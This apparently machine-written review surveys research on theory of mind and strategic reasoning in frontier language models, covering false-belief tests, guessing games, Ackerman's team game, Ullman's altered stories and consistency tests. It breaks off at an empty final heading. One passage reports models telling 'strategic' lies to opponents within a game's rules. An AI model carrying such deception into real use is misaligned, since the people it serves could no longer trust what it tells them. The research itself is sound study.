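# Theory of Mind and Strategic Reasoning in Frontier Language Models: How the Models Differ

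## What the two abilities are and how they are tested in language models

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict or influence what they do. Strategic reasoning is the ability to choose well when the result depends on what others do. Psychologists have long studied theory of mind, often in children, and economists have long studied strategic reasoning, often with simple games. Researchers now use versions of these tests and games on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The strongest are called frontier models and come from a few developers. Each developer's successive models form a family, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini.

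Interest in these abilities comes partly from companies that want models to negotiate, trade or manage supplies on someone's behalf. Kader and Lee (2025) point out in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that such work requires beliefs about how the other parties will act. If one side's model is better at it, that side may be able to exploit the other.

### Theory of mind

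The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe a belief directly, so anyone who attributes one is making an inference and using it to predict behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how people do this. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) sets out the main accounts. One holds that people have something like a small scientific theory of how minds work, and another that they use their own reasoning but start from the other person's beliefs. In easy cases both methods give the same prediction, so a correct prediction does not show how someone reached it.

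The standard test is the false-belief task, in which someone misses a change and the test subject must say, or act on, what that person still believes. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) gives a typical story. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. His sister Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Murat comes back wanting his chocolate, and the subject is asked where he will look for it.

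The correct answer is the drawer, because Murat did not see the chocolate being moved to the toy box. A child who says "the toy box" has reported where the chocolate is, not where Murat thinks it is. Children usually start to get this right at around four, and younger children who fail mostly name the true location instead of guessing at random.

A longer version of the story involves beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Murat passes the window and sees Ayla hide the chocolate, but Ayla does not notice him. She will wrongly expect him to look in the drawer, because she thinks he still believes the chocolate is there. Psychologists call reasoning about what Ayla thinks Murat believes second-order theory of mind. First-order theory of mind is reasoning about what Murat believes, and zero-order reasoning involves only the facts.

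The longer story doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A child who wrongly answers "the toy box" could be reporting where the chocolate is or where Murat believes it is. To separate the two, a further twist has the children's mother move the chocolate to the TV stand while both are away. Now "the TV stand" indicates zero-order reasoning, "the toy box" indicates first-order reasoning, and only "the drawer" is correct. Much of the work in testing language models consists of finding versions of a task in which different ways of thinking lead to different answers.

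### Strategic reasoning

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given how the others play. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. A player's equilibrium strategy may not be the best response to an opponent who departs from the equilibrium. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Against someone who always plays Rock, that strategy breaks even on average, while Paper wins every round.

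The game "guess two thirds of the average" shows the same thing with more steps. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects 22 picks 15. Further steps lead towards 0, which is the equilibrium because if everyone picks 0, the target is 0 and nobody gains by changing their number. No other shared number is stable. If everyone picked 30, for example, the target would be 20, and any player could win by picking a slightly lower number.

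But 0, the equilibrium guess, is often a bad one. Suppose ten of eleven players guess 33. If the eleventh guesses 0, the average is 30 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is 20. The eleventh player is 20 away and loses to the others, who are 13 away. A guess of 22 would have won clearly, because the target would have been 21.3. The main difficulty in the game is judging what kind of players the others are, since the arithmetic is simple.

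Economists describe such players by their level. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and a level-*k* player responds to players one level below. In this game the level-*k* guess is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which gives 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and so on. A related model, the cognitive hierarchy, relaxes the crude assumption that all the other players are at the same level and lets each player face a mixture of all the lower levels. In an example from Kader and Lee, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others guess at random and 60% are at level 1. The expected average is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the player guesses about 27 instead of 22.

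Treating *k* as a score for intelligence is risky because it can understate a player's ability. A player who can follow the chain all the way to 0 but expects to meet beginners will correctly say 22. *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability* describes one model in which players choose the number of steps based on their abilities and the stakes. *k* can also overstate a language model's ability, since this is a textbook game and the model may repeat the textbook answer of 0.

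The two abilities overlap but are not the same. Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, chose the guessing game for a brain-imaging study because it is suited to testing whether players take the thinking of others into account. With only two players, though, they don't need to do this. The lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose, and a player can work this out with algebra alone. The question about Murat's chocolate does require thinking about someone else's mind, but it involves no choice with consequences.

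### Three kinds of test

In the simplest test, the model is an onlooker who reads a story like Murat's and says what a character believes or will do. Such questions take little effort to run, have a clear answer key and allow direct comparison with people. But Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, notes that training text is full of people acting on what they know and probably contains the classic tests themselves, so a model could answer by matching the pattern of a story without tracking anybody's belief.

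A second objection, which would hold even for a brand-new story, is that a model may predict what others do without adapting to them. In *Position*, a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. We assume that the two go together in people, so we expect someone who can see that an opponent always plays Rock to play Paper. They argue that we cannot assume this of a language model. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the total over all rounds of what the best possible response would have earned minus what the model earned. If a win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a player who mixes the three moves evenly against constant Rock has an expected regret of 1 per round, however well they predict the next Rock.

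Some tasks therefore require the model to act on what others know. Ackerman built one as a text game. The model shares a room with a teammate and two opponents, or sometimes fewer people, while objects go in and out of containers and characters come and go. At the end, one character must name the contents of a certain container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model may tell somebody something or ask somebody something, either of which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. If the teammate must answer and left before the contents changed, the model should tell the teammate what the container holds. If the teammate saw everything, the model should pass. If the model must answer and was out of the room at the end while its teammate stayed, it should ask the teammate. Ackerman balanced the cases so that a fixed habit, such as always telling,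 scores 50%.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reverses the false-belief story. The model receives the beliefs that the characters should end up with and has to bring them about, over many steps, by moving people between rooms and objects between containers. For instance, to leave Murat with a false belief about where his chocolate is, the model would have to get him out of the room before moving the chocolate.

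Success on such a task is better evidence than a correct answer to a question, because the model has used the belief to act. Failure is harder to interpret, because *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) lists several possible causes: a model may misunderstand the events, be wrong about who saw them, lose track of an earlier belief, or get all of that right and then plan badly. The other characters in these tasks watch, remember and answer, but they do not try to outwit anyone.

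Testing strategic reasoning requires a live opponent. Well-known games such as poker are poor tests because models' training data covers them at length, and any fixed set of games stops distinguishing the best models as they improve. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a program that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards. One game uses an eight-card deck, lets players peek at each other's cards at some risk, and adds a round of Press, Hold or Bluff. Each pair of models plays two deals from the same random seed, swapping seats in between to even out the advantage of either seat.

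A match of this kind shows whether a model can compete with an opponent who is also trying to win, but not why it succeeds. Reading the rules carefully, counting cards and planning ahead all help win chips, and a model might win through these alone, without considering what the opponent believes. In GENSTRAT, every match is a single deal and the models keep no memory between matches, so it tests reasoning about what an opponent is likely to do and gives models little chance to learn a particular opponent's habits.

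### Traces, scaffolds and dispositions

Many current models can write a reasoning trace, which is text a model writes for itself before it answers. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Ackerman calls a model "thinking" when it may write such text first and "nonthinking" when it must give its choice at once. This makes a large difference in practice, because a thinking model can copy out the story and check line by line who saw what, whereas a nonthinking model has to work out the answer in a single pass through its network. The same model with and without a trace is therefore best treated as two test subjects, and comparisons between model families mean little if they mix the two conditions.

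Traces may also be unreliable evidence of why a model did something. Riemer and colleagues warn that a model's convincing account of its choice may have little to do with how it made that choice.

Every model plays games through a scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A model that uses such tools over many steps toward a goal is called an agent. GENSTRAT uses a simple scaffold consisting of a rulebook, a record of what the player has seen, a menu of legal moves, and a parser that reads the model's reply and picks a random legal move if it cannot interpret it. Even a simple scaffold can distort a test's results. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their earlier experiments and found that a 1,024-token limit had led some models to return empty answers, which the parser silently replaced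 with fixed moves, so part of the recorded "strategy" came from the parser. One safeguard is to run the same model under more than one scaffold, as in *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament among objects that models design.

A model's capability, what it is able to do, also differs from its disposition, what it tends to do when it has several options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. If a model cooperates anyway, the move alone is not enough to tell whether it failed to see this, saw it but expected a defection to bring retaliation in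 later rounds, or simply tends to cooperate.

Some tests can measure capability and disposition separately. In Ackerman's game, when an opponent is about to answer, passing and lying to the opponent both count as correct. The score therefore reflects capability, while the choice between passing and lying reflects disposition.

### Ratings

Results from many matches usually end up as a rating, a number for each player chosen so that the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. The best-known system is Elo, from chess. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) gives the standard formula for the expected score of player A against player B, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half:

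$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Without draws, A's odds of winning are 10 to 1.

Predictions depend only on the gap between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of them. Ratings among language models therefore don't show how the models would fare against people unless people played in the same pool. A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, and such cycles are to be expected if playing styles matter. Shadarevian and colleagues also give each model one number, but they fit it to the margin in chips instead of to wins, so a narrow win counts for less than a large one.

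### Four views of how the models differ

Researchers disagree about whether the best models now match people at theory of mind. Ackerman argues that they do on tasks in which a model must track what somebody else knows, while others argue that test scores do not show an understanding of minds. The dispute began with reports in 2023 that language models did about as well as children on false-belief tasks, and it continued over GPT-4. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that a theory of mind has to be a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. This causal model should combine beliefs and desires systematically, apply to unfamiliar settings, and give consistent results whether one reasons from beliefs to actions or from actions to beliefs.

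Researchers disagree partly about what counts as theory of mind. Pechon-Elkins and Chun count any behaviour consistent with keeping, updating and using a representation of other minds, whatever the mechanism, so by their standard a good enough record of play is sufficient evidence. The rest of the disagreement is empirical. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes associative theory of mind, a learned link from cues to behaviour, from causal theory of mind, which supports plans to change what someone thinks. A model with only the associative kind should do worse when a task's surface details change but its logic stays the same, or when the model has to influence someone instead of predicting what they will do.

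The other two views are more about how models differ from each other than how they compare with people. Shadarevian and colleagues argue that, in their family of betting games, strategic skill behaves like one general ability, with newer and larger models generally ahead. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that model families have "strategic fingerprints", lasting styles of play that make some more forgiving or more ruthless than others. Both views could be partly true. If skill is general, a model's rank in one game should predict its rank in the next, whereas if style matters more, its rank should change with its opponents. A forgiving player does well against players who return favours and badly against those who exploit them, unless it notices which kind it is facing and adapts.

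## The case that leading models can track what others know and believe

Some researchers think the best models now match people at theory of mind, meaning that a model can work out who knows what and act on it, whether or not it does so the way a person does. The evidence for this view has become stronger even with harder tests. By 2024, GPT-4 matched adults on many questions about stories. In 2026, some models also chose the right actions in an unfamiliar game. They made more errors there when a character's knowledge changed more times, as one would expect if they were tracking that knowledge.

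### The early results

Michal Kosinski opened the debate in 2023 with work later published as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, each with eight scenarios. In one scenario a character holds a false belief, in three close variants the character's belief is true, and the other four are reversed versions of these. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight right. A model that always gave the false-belief answer would fail, and one that guessed between two answers would solve about one task in 256. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues replied that Kosinski's controls exclude simple rules of thumb but that other explanations, such as associative learning, still need testing.

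*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests. GPT-4 beat people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters in short stories say things they do not mean. It matched them on false belief, where nearly everyone scored full marks, and did worse only on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Lisa calls her friend's newly bought curtains horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew they were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it got every item right, so it could draw the inference but had held back from committing to it. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, beat people on the original faux pas test, apparently because it leaned towards answering that characters didn't know things.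 Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people altered false-belief stories of the kind Ullman had used in 2023 to make models fail, and the people failed on half of the alterations too.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) reports the boldest of these early findings. GPT-4 and people judged whether statements about seven new stories were true or false, with up to six mental states nested inside one another. (The paper counts the reader's own belief, so its sixth order is the fifth order in the usage above.) GPT-4 got 89% right overall, and people got 90%. At the sixth order GPT-4 scored 93% to people's 82%, and at the fifth it scored 82% to their 98%. Only the fifth-order gap was statistically significant, so the abstract overstates the sixth-order result by presenting it as better than human. But the human score is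 based on the majority answer to each statement, drawn from over 29,000 responses, and is usually harder to match than a typical person's score.

GPT-4 did less well on broader tests. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers a wide range of social abilities, it scored 75.3% against 86.1% for people, although one version of GPT-4 outscored people on false belief. In all of these tests, the model was also an observer of the situation rather than a participant.

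### Ask, tell or pass

In Ackerman's text game, published in March 2026, the model takes part in the story. A player loses half a point for asking or telling somebody something, loses nothing for passing, and earns one point for a correct answer at the end. Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers, all released since May 2024, and ten people. Each person played all 26 scenarios once, and each model played them ten times with different objects.

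In one scenario, everybody watches an orange go into a bag. The model's teammate, B, leaves the room, and then an opponent leaves too. B will have to say what is in the bag. Nobody has touched the orange since B saw it go in, so B will answer correctly without help. Passing earns the team a full point and telling B earns it half a point, so the model should pass. If someone had swapped the orange for a stapler after B left, B would say "orange" and score nothing, so the model should tell B about the stapler and earn the half point. B is outside the room in both cases, and the right action depends only on whether B's belief is still true.

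The scenarios fall into four conditions:

- In Teammate Knowledge, the teammate either is in the room and knows the contents or has left and is now wrong about them.
- In True vs False Belief, the teammate has always left and may be right or wrong, as in the example with the orange.
- In Teammate vs Opponent, somebody lacks information, and the model should share or seek it only within its own team.
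- In Self Knowledge, the model itself must answer, and it either is in the room or has left while others stayed behind.

### What models do without a reasoning trace

Ackerman concludes that without a trace, models older than GPT-5 do no better than chance, while the most recent ones reach human level at modelling others and none can model itself. The scores of individual models are less tidy. These are the percentages of correct actions for seven of the more capable ones, where a fixed habit scores 50:

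| Model, no trace | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Teammate vs Opponent | Self Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98 | 98 | 78 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98 | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 60 | 68 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77 | 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 57 | 48 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 63 | 77 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83 | 58 | 54 | 60 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scores 90% on Teammate Knowledge, so older models don't fail everything. However, a model could pass this task with the rule "tell your teammate if they have left the room", without considering what the teammate believes. The same rule would score 50% on True vs False Belief, where six of the seven models score between 53% and 63%. Only GPT-5.2-chat passes both tasks, so the evidence that a model can track beliefs in a single pass through its network comes largely from that model.

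Seven of the weakest models, including GPT-4o Mini, two Qwen models and Kimi K2, did worse than a coin toss, averaging 44% on Teammate Knowledge and 43% on True vs False Belief. But when Ackerman asked them directly whether the teammate knew what was in the container, they were right 86% of the time. This is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues warned about. GPT-4o Mini was right only 16% of the time even when asked directly what the teammate believed, and whenever it was wrong, it named the real contents, as younger children do with Murat's chocolate.

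### Evidence that the models track beliefs

A model could score well by using a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Ackerman made the scenarios harder in two ways to look for signs that models track what others know and believe.

One set of scenarios added events that didn't change who knew what. If models succeeded by matching the surface of the text, or if long descriptions confused them, these additions should have lowered accuracy. For models without a reasoning trace, the effect was small and had no consistent direction. The other set kept the number of events the same but changed somebody's state of knowledge more often. For example, while B is outside, one move makes B's belief false and a later move makes it true again. Accuracy fell on this set among the models that had been succeeding. A system that keeps a record of B's belief has to update it at each of these changes, and could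 make an error each time.

This is good evidence, but the moves that change B's belief also change what is in the container, so a model that tracked only the container's contents might also make mistakes more often. Ackerman calls the result suggestive.

In a further control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and left the rules and payoffs alone. On True vs False Belief, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 60% to 100% and Gemini 3 Flash from 57% to 100%. Both models understood the game and could choose the right action when given the beliefs. Their earlier errors came from failing to work out those beliefs from the events. Among the seven weakest models, only Kimi K2 clearly benefited, so the others also had trouble turning beliefs into actions.

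Memorisation probably does not explain the successes. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens in total, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found few or no copies of most of them. Developers do not publish their own training data, so similar games could still be in it.

### The model's own ignorance

Every model without a reasoning trace did badly in the Self Knowledge condition. In one scenario, an opponent puts an apple in a box, the model leaves the room, and the model will later have to say what is in the box. The others are still inside, and under the rules the model will not hear about anything they do there. Ackerman counts asking the teammate as correct. GPT-5 without a reasoning trace chose to pass instead. Five of the seven models in the table scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by always passing. Skill at the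 other conditions did not predict skill at this one, and newer models did no better than older ones. The ten people tested found it no harder than the other conditions. Ackerman notes that a similar ability appears in children only after the age of six.

The payoffs make this result less clear than it seems. If the chance that the apple is still in the box is *p*, passing earns *p* points on average, while asking an honest teammate earns a guaranteed half point. Asking is better only if *p* is below one half, and the rules don't specify how often people move things. A player could know that its information might be out of date but still pass because it thinks a swap is unlikely. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 compares the options in roughly this way and then passes.

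The control with the list of beliefs counts against the reading that the models were passing because they had judged the odds. The payoffs were the same, yet the five models that had scored 50% now scored 100%. But the list also contained a reminder that things can happen while the player is out of the room. The safest conclusion is that a model answering at once does not take this possibility into account unless reminded of it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, finds that recent models can to some degree judge how confident they should be in their own knowledge and make decisions on that basis, so this failure does not amount to a general lack of self-knowledge.

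### What a reasoning trace adds

When Ackerman let models write a reasoning trace before acting, even older ones did well at modelling others, and the best came close to a perfect score in all four conditions. The trace helped most with withholding information. Without one, models tend to tell the answerer what is in the container whether or not they should. In the orange scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 told B about the orange when it had no trace, but when it had one, it passed after writing that B had seen the orange go in.

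Reasoning traces also helped some models in Self Knowledge. GPT-5 had immediately chosen to pass in the apple scenario, but with a trace it wrote that the others could have moved things after it left, and it asked its teammate. Models succeeded less consistently here than in other conditions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, asked in one scenario but chose to pass in a nearly identical one. Models took the right action more often when they called themselves "I" in their traces than when they used "you", although very heavy use of "I" was associated with models insisting that they knew things. Extra changes of knowledge reduced accuracy in the other conditions but not in this one, which suggests that models may solve it by reasoning about the rules instead of tracking their own state.

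Thinking models also lied more, which the rules allow. Misleading an opponent who knows the answer loses a team half a point but stops the other team from scoring a full point, so the liar's team ends up half a point better off relative to its rival. If the opponent is already wrong, a lie loses the half point for no benefit. Ackerman calls lying in the first case and passing in the second "strategic deception." Thinking models were much better at this, but they also told more pointless lies. The weakest models, which produced no reasoning trace, managed it only 8% of the time.

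The right choice depends on what the opponent believes, so well-chosen lies are further evidence of belief tracking. But they are a poor measure of differences between model families. The newest versions Ackerman tested (Anthropic's 4.6 series, OpenAI's 5.4 series and Google's 3.1 series) lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests this may be because developers trained the models' character. If so, the models became less inclined to lie while the underlying ability stayed the same or grew.

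### New ability or steadier use of an old one?

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) studied what reasoning contributes in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave four thinking models (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) established psychological tests and newly written variants of Ullman's altered stories. They also tested Claude with thinking switched off. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned full marks, and a model that corrected itself when questioned could earn half.

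Claude did so well on the established tests without a trace that adding one could improve its scores only a little. Its scores on false belief were the same either way, and on stories with several levels of nested beliefs it scored 92% without a trace and 100% with one. The gap was wider on the altered stories, where Claude scored 70% without a trace and 100% with one, excluding two alterations that no model solved.

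In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without a reasoning trace answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had put the toys in himself. So it already had what it needed to solve the problem but had failed to use it the first time. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. They support this with earlier work showing that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce before that training, given enough attempts.

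Their conclusion fits the example of Jake, but the experiment is small, and Claude with thinking off is not an untrained model. A proper test would sample the untrained version of a model many times and check whether the right answer ever appears, which de Haan and colleagues leave to others. Some older results that they reprint also fit poorly with the idea of steadier use. On one set of stories, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, scored 100% when a character's belief was false and 36% when it was true. GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, scored 38.5% when the belief was false and 80.5% when it was true. The trace seems to have replaced a bias towards one answer with a bias towards the other. In Ackerman's game, which used newer models, traces instead helped most when the teammate's belief was true.

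The two alterations that no model solved both depend on what a character can see. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu will see the flower there on coming back in, but Claude described the story in its trace as a classic false-belief task and chose the chest. De Haan and colleagues argue that the story requires picturing the scene, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly traces many errors on altered stories to weak models of the physical world. On that explanation, models may still be able to represent beliefs, but they have trouble with part of working out what people know, which is working out what they can see.

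Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three benchmarks in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* and found no consistent benefit from reasoning. Thinking models did better than non-thinking models on *ToMBench*, but worse in every pairing on a benchmark of conversations and in most pairings on a test of deeply nested beliefs. On the last test, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest.

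Their set-up may explain part of this. Where they could, they limited each output to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length at which that limit would cut them off. Some of these models may have reached the limit before answering, as happened in the earlier experiments that Pechon-Elkins and Chun re-examined. When Gong and colleagues stopped one small Qwen model after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. That result is equally consistent with their view that too much thinking does harm and with the limit cutting off answers.

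### How far the room generalises

Ackerman recruited the ten human players through online channels for people who work on AI alignment, and suspects that they were cleverer and more attentive than most. That would make "human level" a demanding standard. But ten people are too few to set it precisely, and they are weak evidence that people find all four conditions about equally easy. Ordinary players might also forget to ask when they have been out of the room, which would narrow the gap between people and models in Self Knowledge.

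The room setup removes much of what makes other people hard to read. The text lists, in order, every event the model is entitled to know about. Under the rules, anyone in the room is aware of everything that happens there, so the model doesn't have to allow for inattention. The rules also identify the teammate and the opponents, so the model never has to infer from people's behaviour whose side they are on. The beliefs are all about which object is in which container, which makes them much simpler than beliefs about a person's motives or whether an offer is sincere. Each scenario ends after a single action, before a deceived opponent could become suspicious.

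## The case that test scores do not show an understanding of minds

Sceptics can accept these scores and still argue that a right answer can come from something other than a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce action. Someone who has such a model can use it both to predict actions and to infer beliefs. If they know that Murat wants his chocolate and believes it is in the drawer, they predict that he will open the drawer. If they see him go to the drawer and know that he wants chocolate, they infer that he believes it is there. Because both answers come from one model, they should be consistent with each other and remain so when the wording or setting changes. If a system's answers become inconsistent after such changes, it probably did not use one model of minds to produce them.

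Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. One is giving the same answers as people, and the other is reaching them by the same computation. In the mirror test, an animal with a dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognising its reflection. Hu and colleagues think that most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns the models' answers, while most of the evidence against it concerns how the models reach them.

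### Small changes to familiar stories

The sceptical case began with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which changed a detail in each of the stories it took from those GPT-3.5 had solved in Kosinski's tests. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label, and GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

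Ullman then made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still put the probability that she believed it held chocolate at 95%, and popcorn at 0%. When the text instead said Sam was delighted to find the bag and ended with "She loves eating", the model gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Together, the answers imply that Sam thinks the bag holds chocolate but is delighted to find it because she loves popcorn. An accidental extra space between two sentences changed the second answer to "chocolate".

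This failure may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps and concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, accept that altered stories can test general reasoning more than theory of mind.

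GPT-3.5's failure on another of Ullman's changes is harder to excuse. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and later both come back. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 99% probability when asked where Mark thinks the cat is, although Mark had put the cat in the box himself. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned that someone in such stories usually looks in the wrong place.

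Ullman argues that a few failures like this should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but cannot do 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorised the easy answers, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 15 models and six sets of tasks. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints.) GPT-4 scored 97.5% on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects but 0% on versions with transparent containers. An older OpenAI model had scored 66.7% on those versions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down the obvious, so models learn to expect a surprising ending. Training a model to be helpful may also lead it to assume that every detail in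 a question matters, including a label that Sam has no reason to believe. A human reader might assume the same, and the people Strachan and colleagues tested failed on half of such alterations.

Thinking models have mostly overcome these particular failures. In the experiment by de Haan and colleagues, they solved all but two of the altered stories. Their success is hard to interpret because the tests have been public for years. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that GPT-4's training data probably already included the older test sets. Shapira and colleagues found that models tended to score best on the oldest sets, which is consistent with contamination, although newer sets are also harder by design. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, "training away", in which developers keep updating their models on new test questions, so a known failure can disappear while the underlying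 computation stays the same. Ullman expected this and apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder.

Ullman also argues that one could reasonably doubt that a model understands minds even if it passed every such test, yet still trust the same tests with children, who see far less text and probably work differently inside. This is a fair point about evidence, but on its own it is a claim that no test result could refute. To strengthen the argument, sceptics need to specify how a system with a causal model of minds would behave differently from one with only a store of patterns.

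### Predictions and explanations that do not fit together

Muchovej and colleagues ran a separate test for each feature they require of a causal model: systematic use of beliefs and desires (coherence), transfer to a new setting (abstraction), and agreement between predictions and explanations (consistency). The tests don't require a model to reason as people do, so in that respect they are less demanding than a comparison with human answers.

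To test coherence, the researchers described a room in which Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what is in each container, and he likes apples, oranges or both. They asked GPT-4o which container he would open for every combination. He should cross the room only if he thinks the basket has something he likes and the box does not, which is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule that takes account of beliefs, likes and distance, and less well with rules that leave some of these out. GPT-4o therefore passed the test, but always answering "the box" would be right 85% of the time.

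The test of abstraction moved the same problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each may be action, romance or a mixture, and the character has beliefs about the films and likes one or both genres. Every situation in the room has an exact counterpart at the festival, with the wait replacing the walk. A system that applied one causal model to both settings should give matching answers, but the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it made inferences from what the character did, those about beliefs correlated fairly well across the settings (0.78), but those about what the character liked hardly correlated (0.18).

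For consistency, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with its explanations inside each setting. They used Bayes' rule, which gives the explanations that a set of predictions implies. For a mental state *m*, an action *a* and the character's other mental states *n*, they write it as:

$$P(m \mid a, n) \propto P(a, n \mid m)\,P(m)$$

GPT-4o's explanations did not match the ones its predictions implied. Since a system might have a theory of mind without following Bayes' rule, the study also used an easier check of whether the action follows from the explanation. Suppose Jason likes only oranges and walks past the box to the basket. "He thinks the box has only apples and the basket has oranges" passes, because someone who believed that would go to the basket. "He thinks both have oranges" fails, because he would then have opened the box. GPT-4o also fell short on this check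 in both settings.

The festival result is the weaker of the two. A reasonable person might mind a short walk but not an 85-minute wait, or the reverse, and so answer differently in the two settings while using the same theory. Muchovej and colleagues themselves think the change from effort to time probably explains part of the drop. The consistency result avoids this problem because it compares answers about the same setting. But the paper reports no human scores for it, so we don't know how consistent ordinary people would be.

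The model Muchovej and colleagues tested is also old. They ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024, and it had to answer immediately. They expect other models to fail the same way, because language models have trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns, but they did not test any. In Ackerman's game, the newer GPT-5.2-chat told true beliefs from false ones far more reliably than GPT-4o did. The Muchovej study is good evidence that a model can do well on ordinary tests without a consistent theory of mind, but weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

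### A conversation and several questions about it

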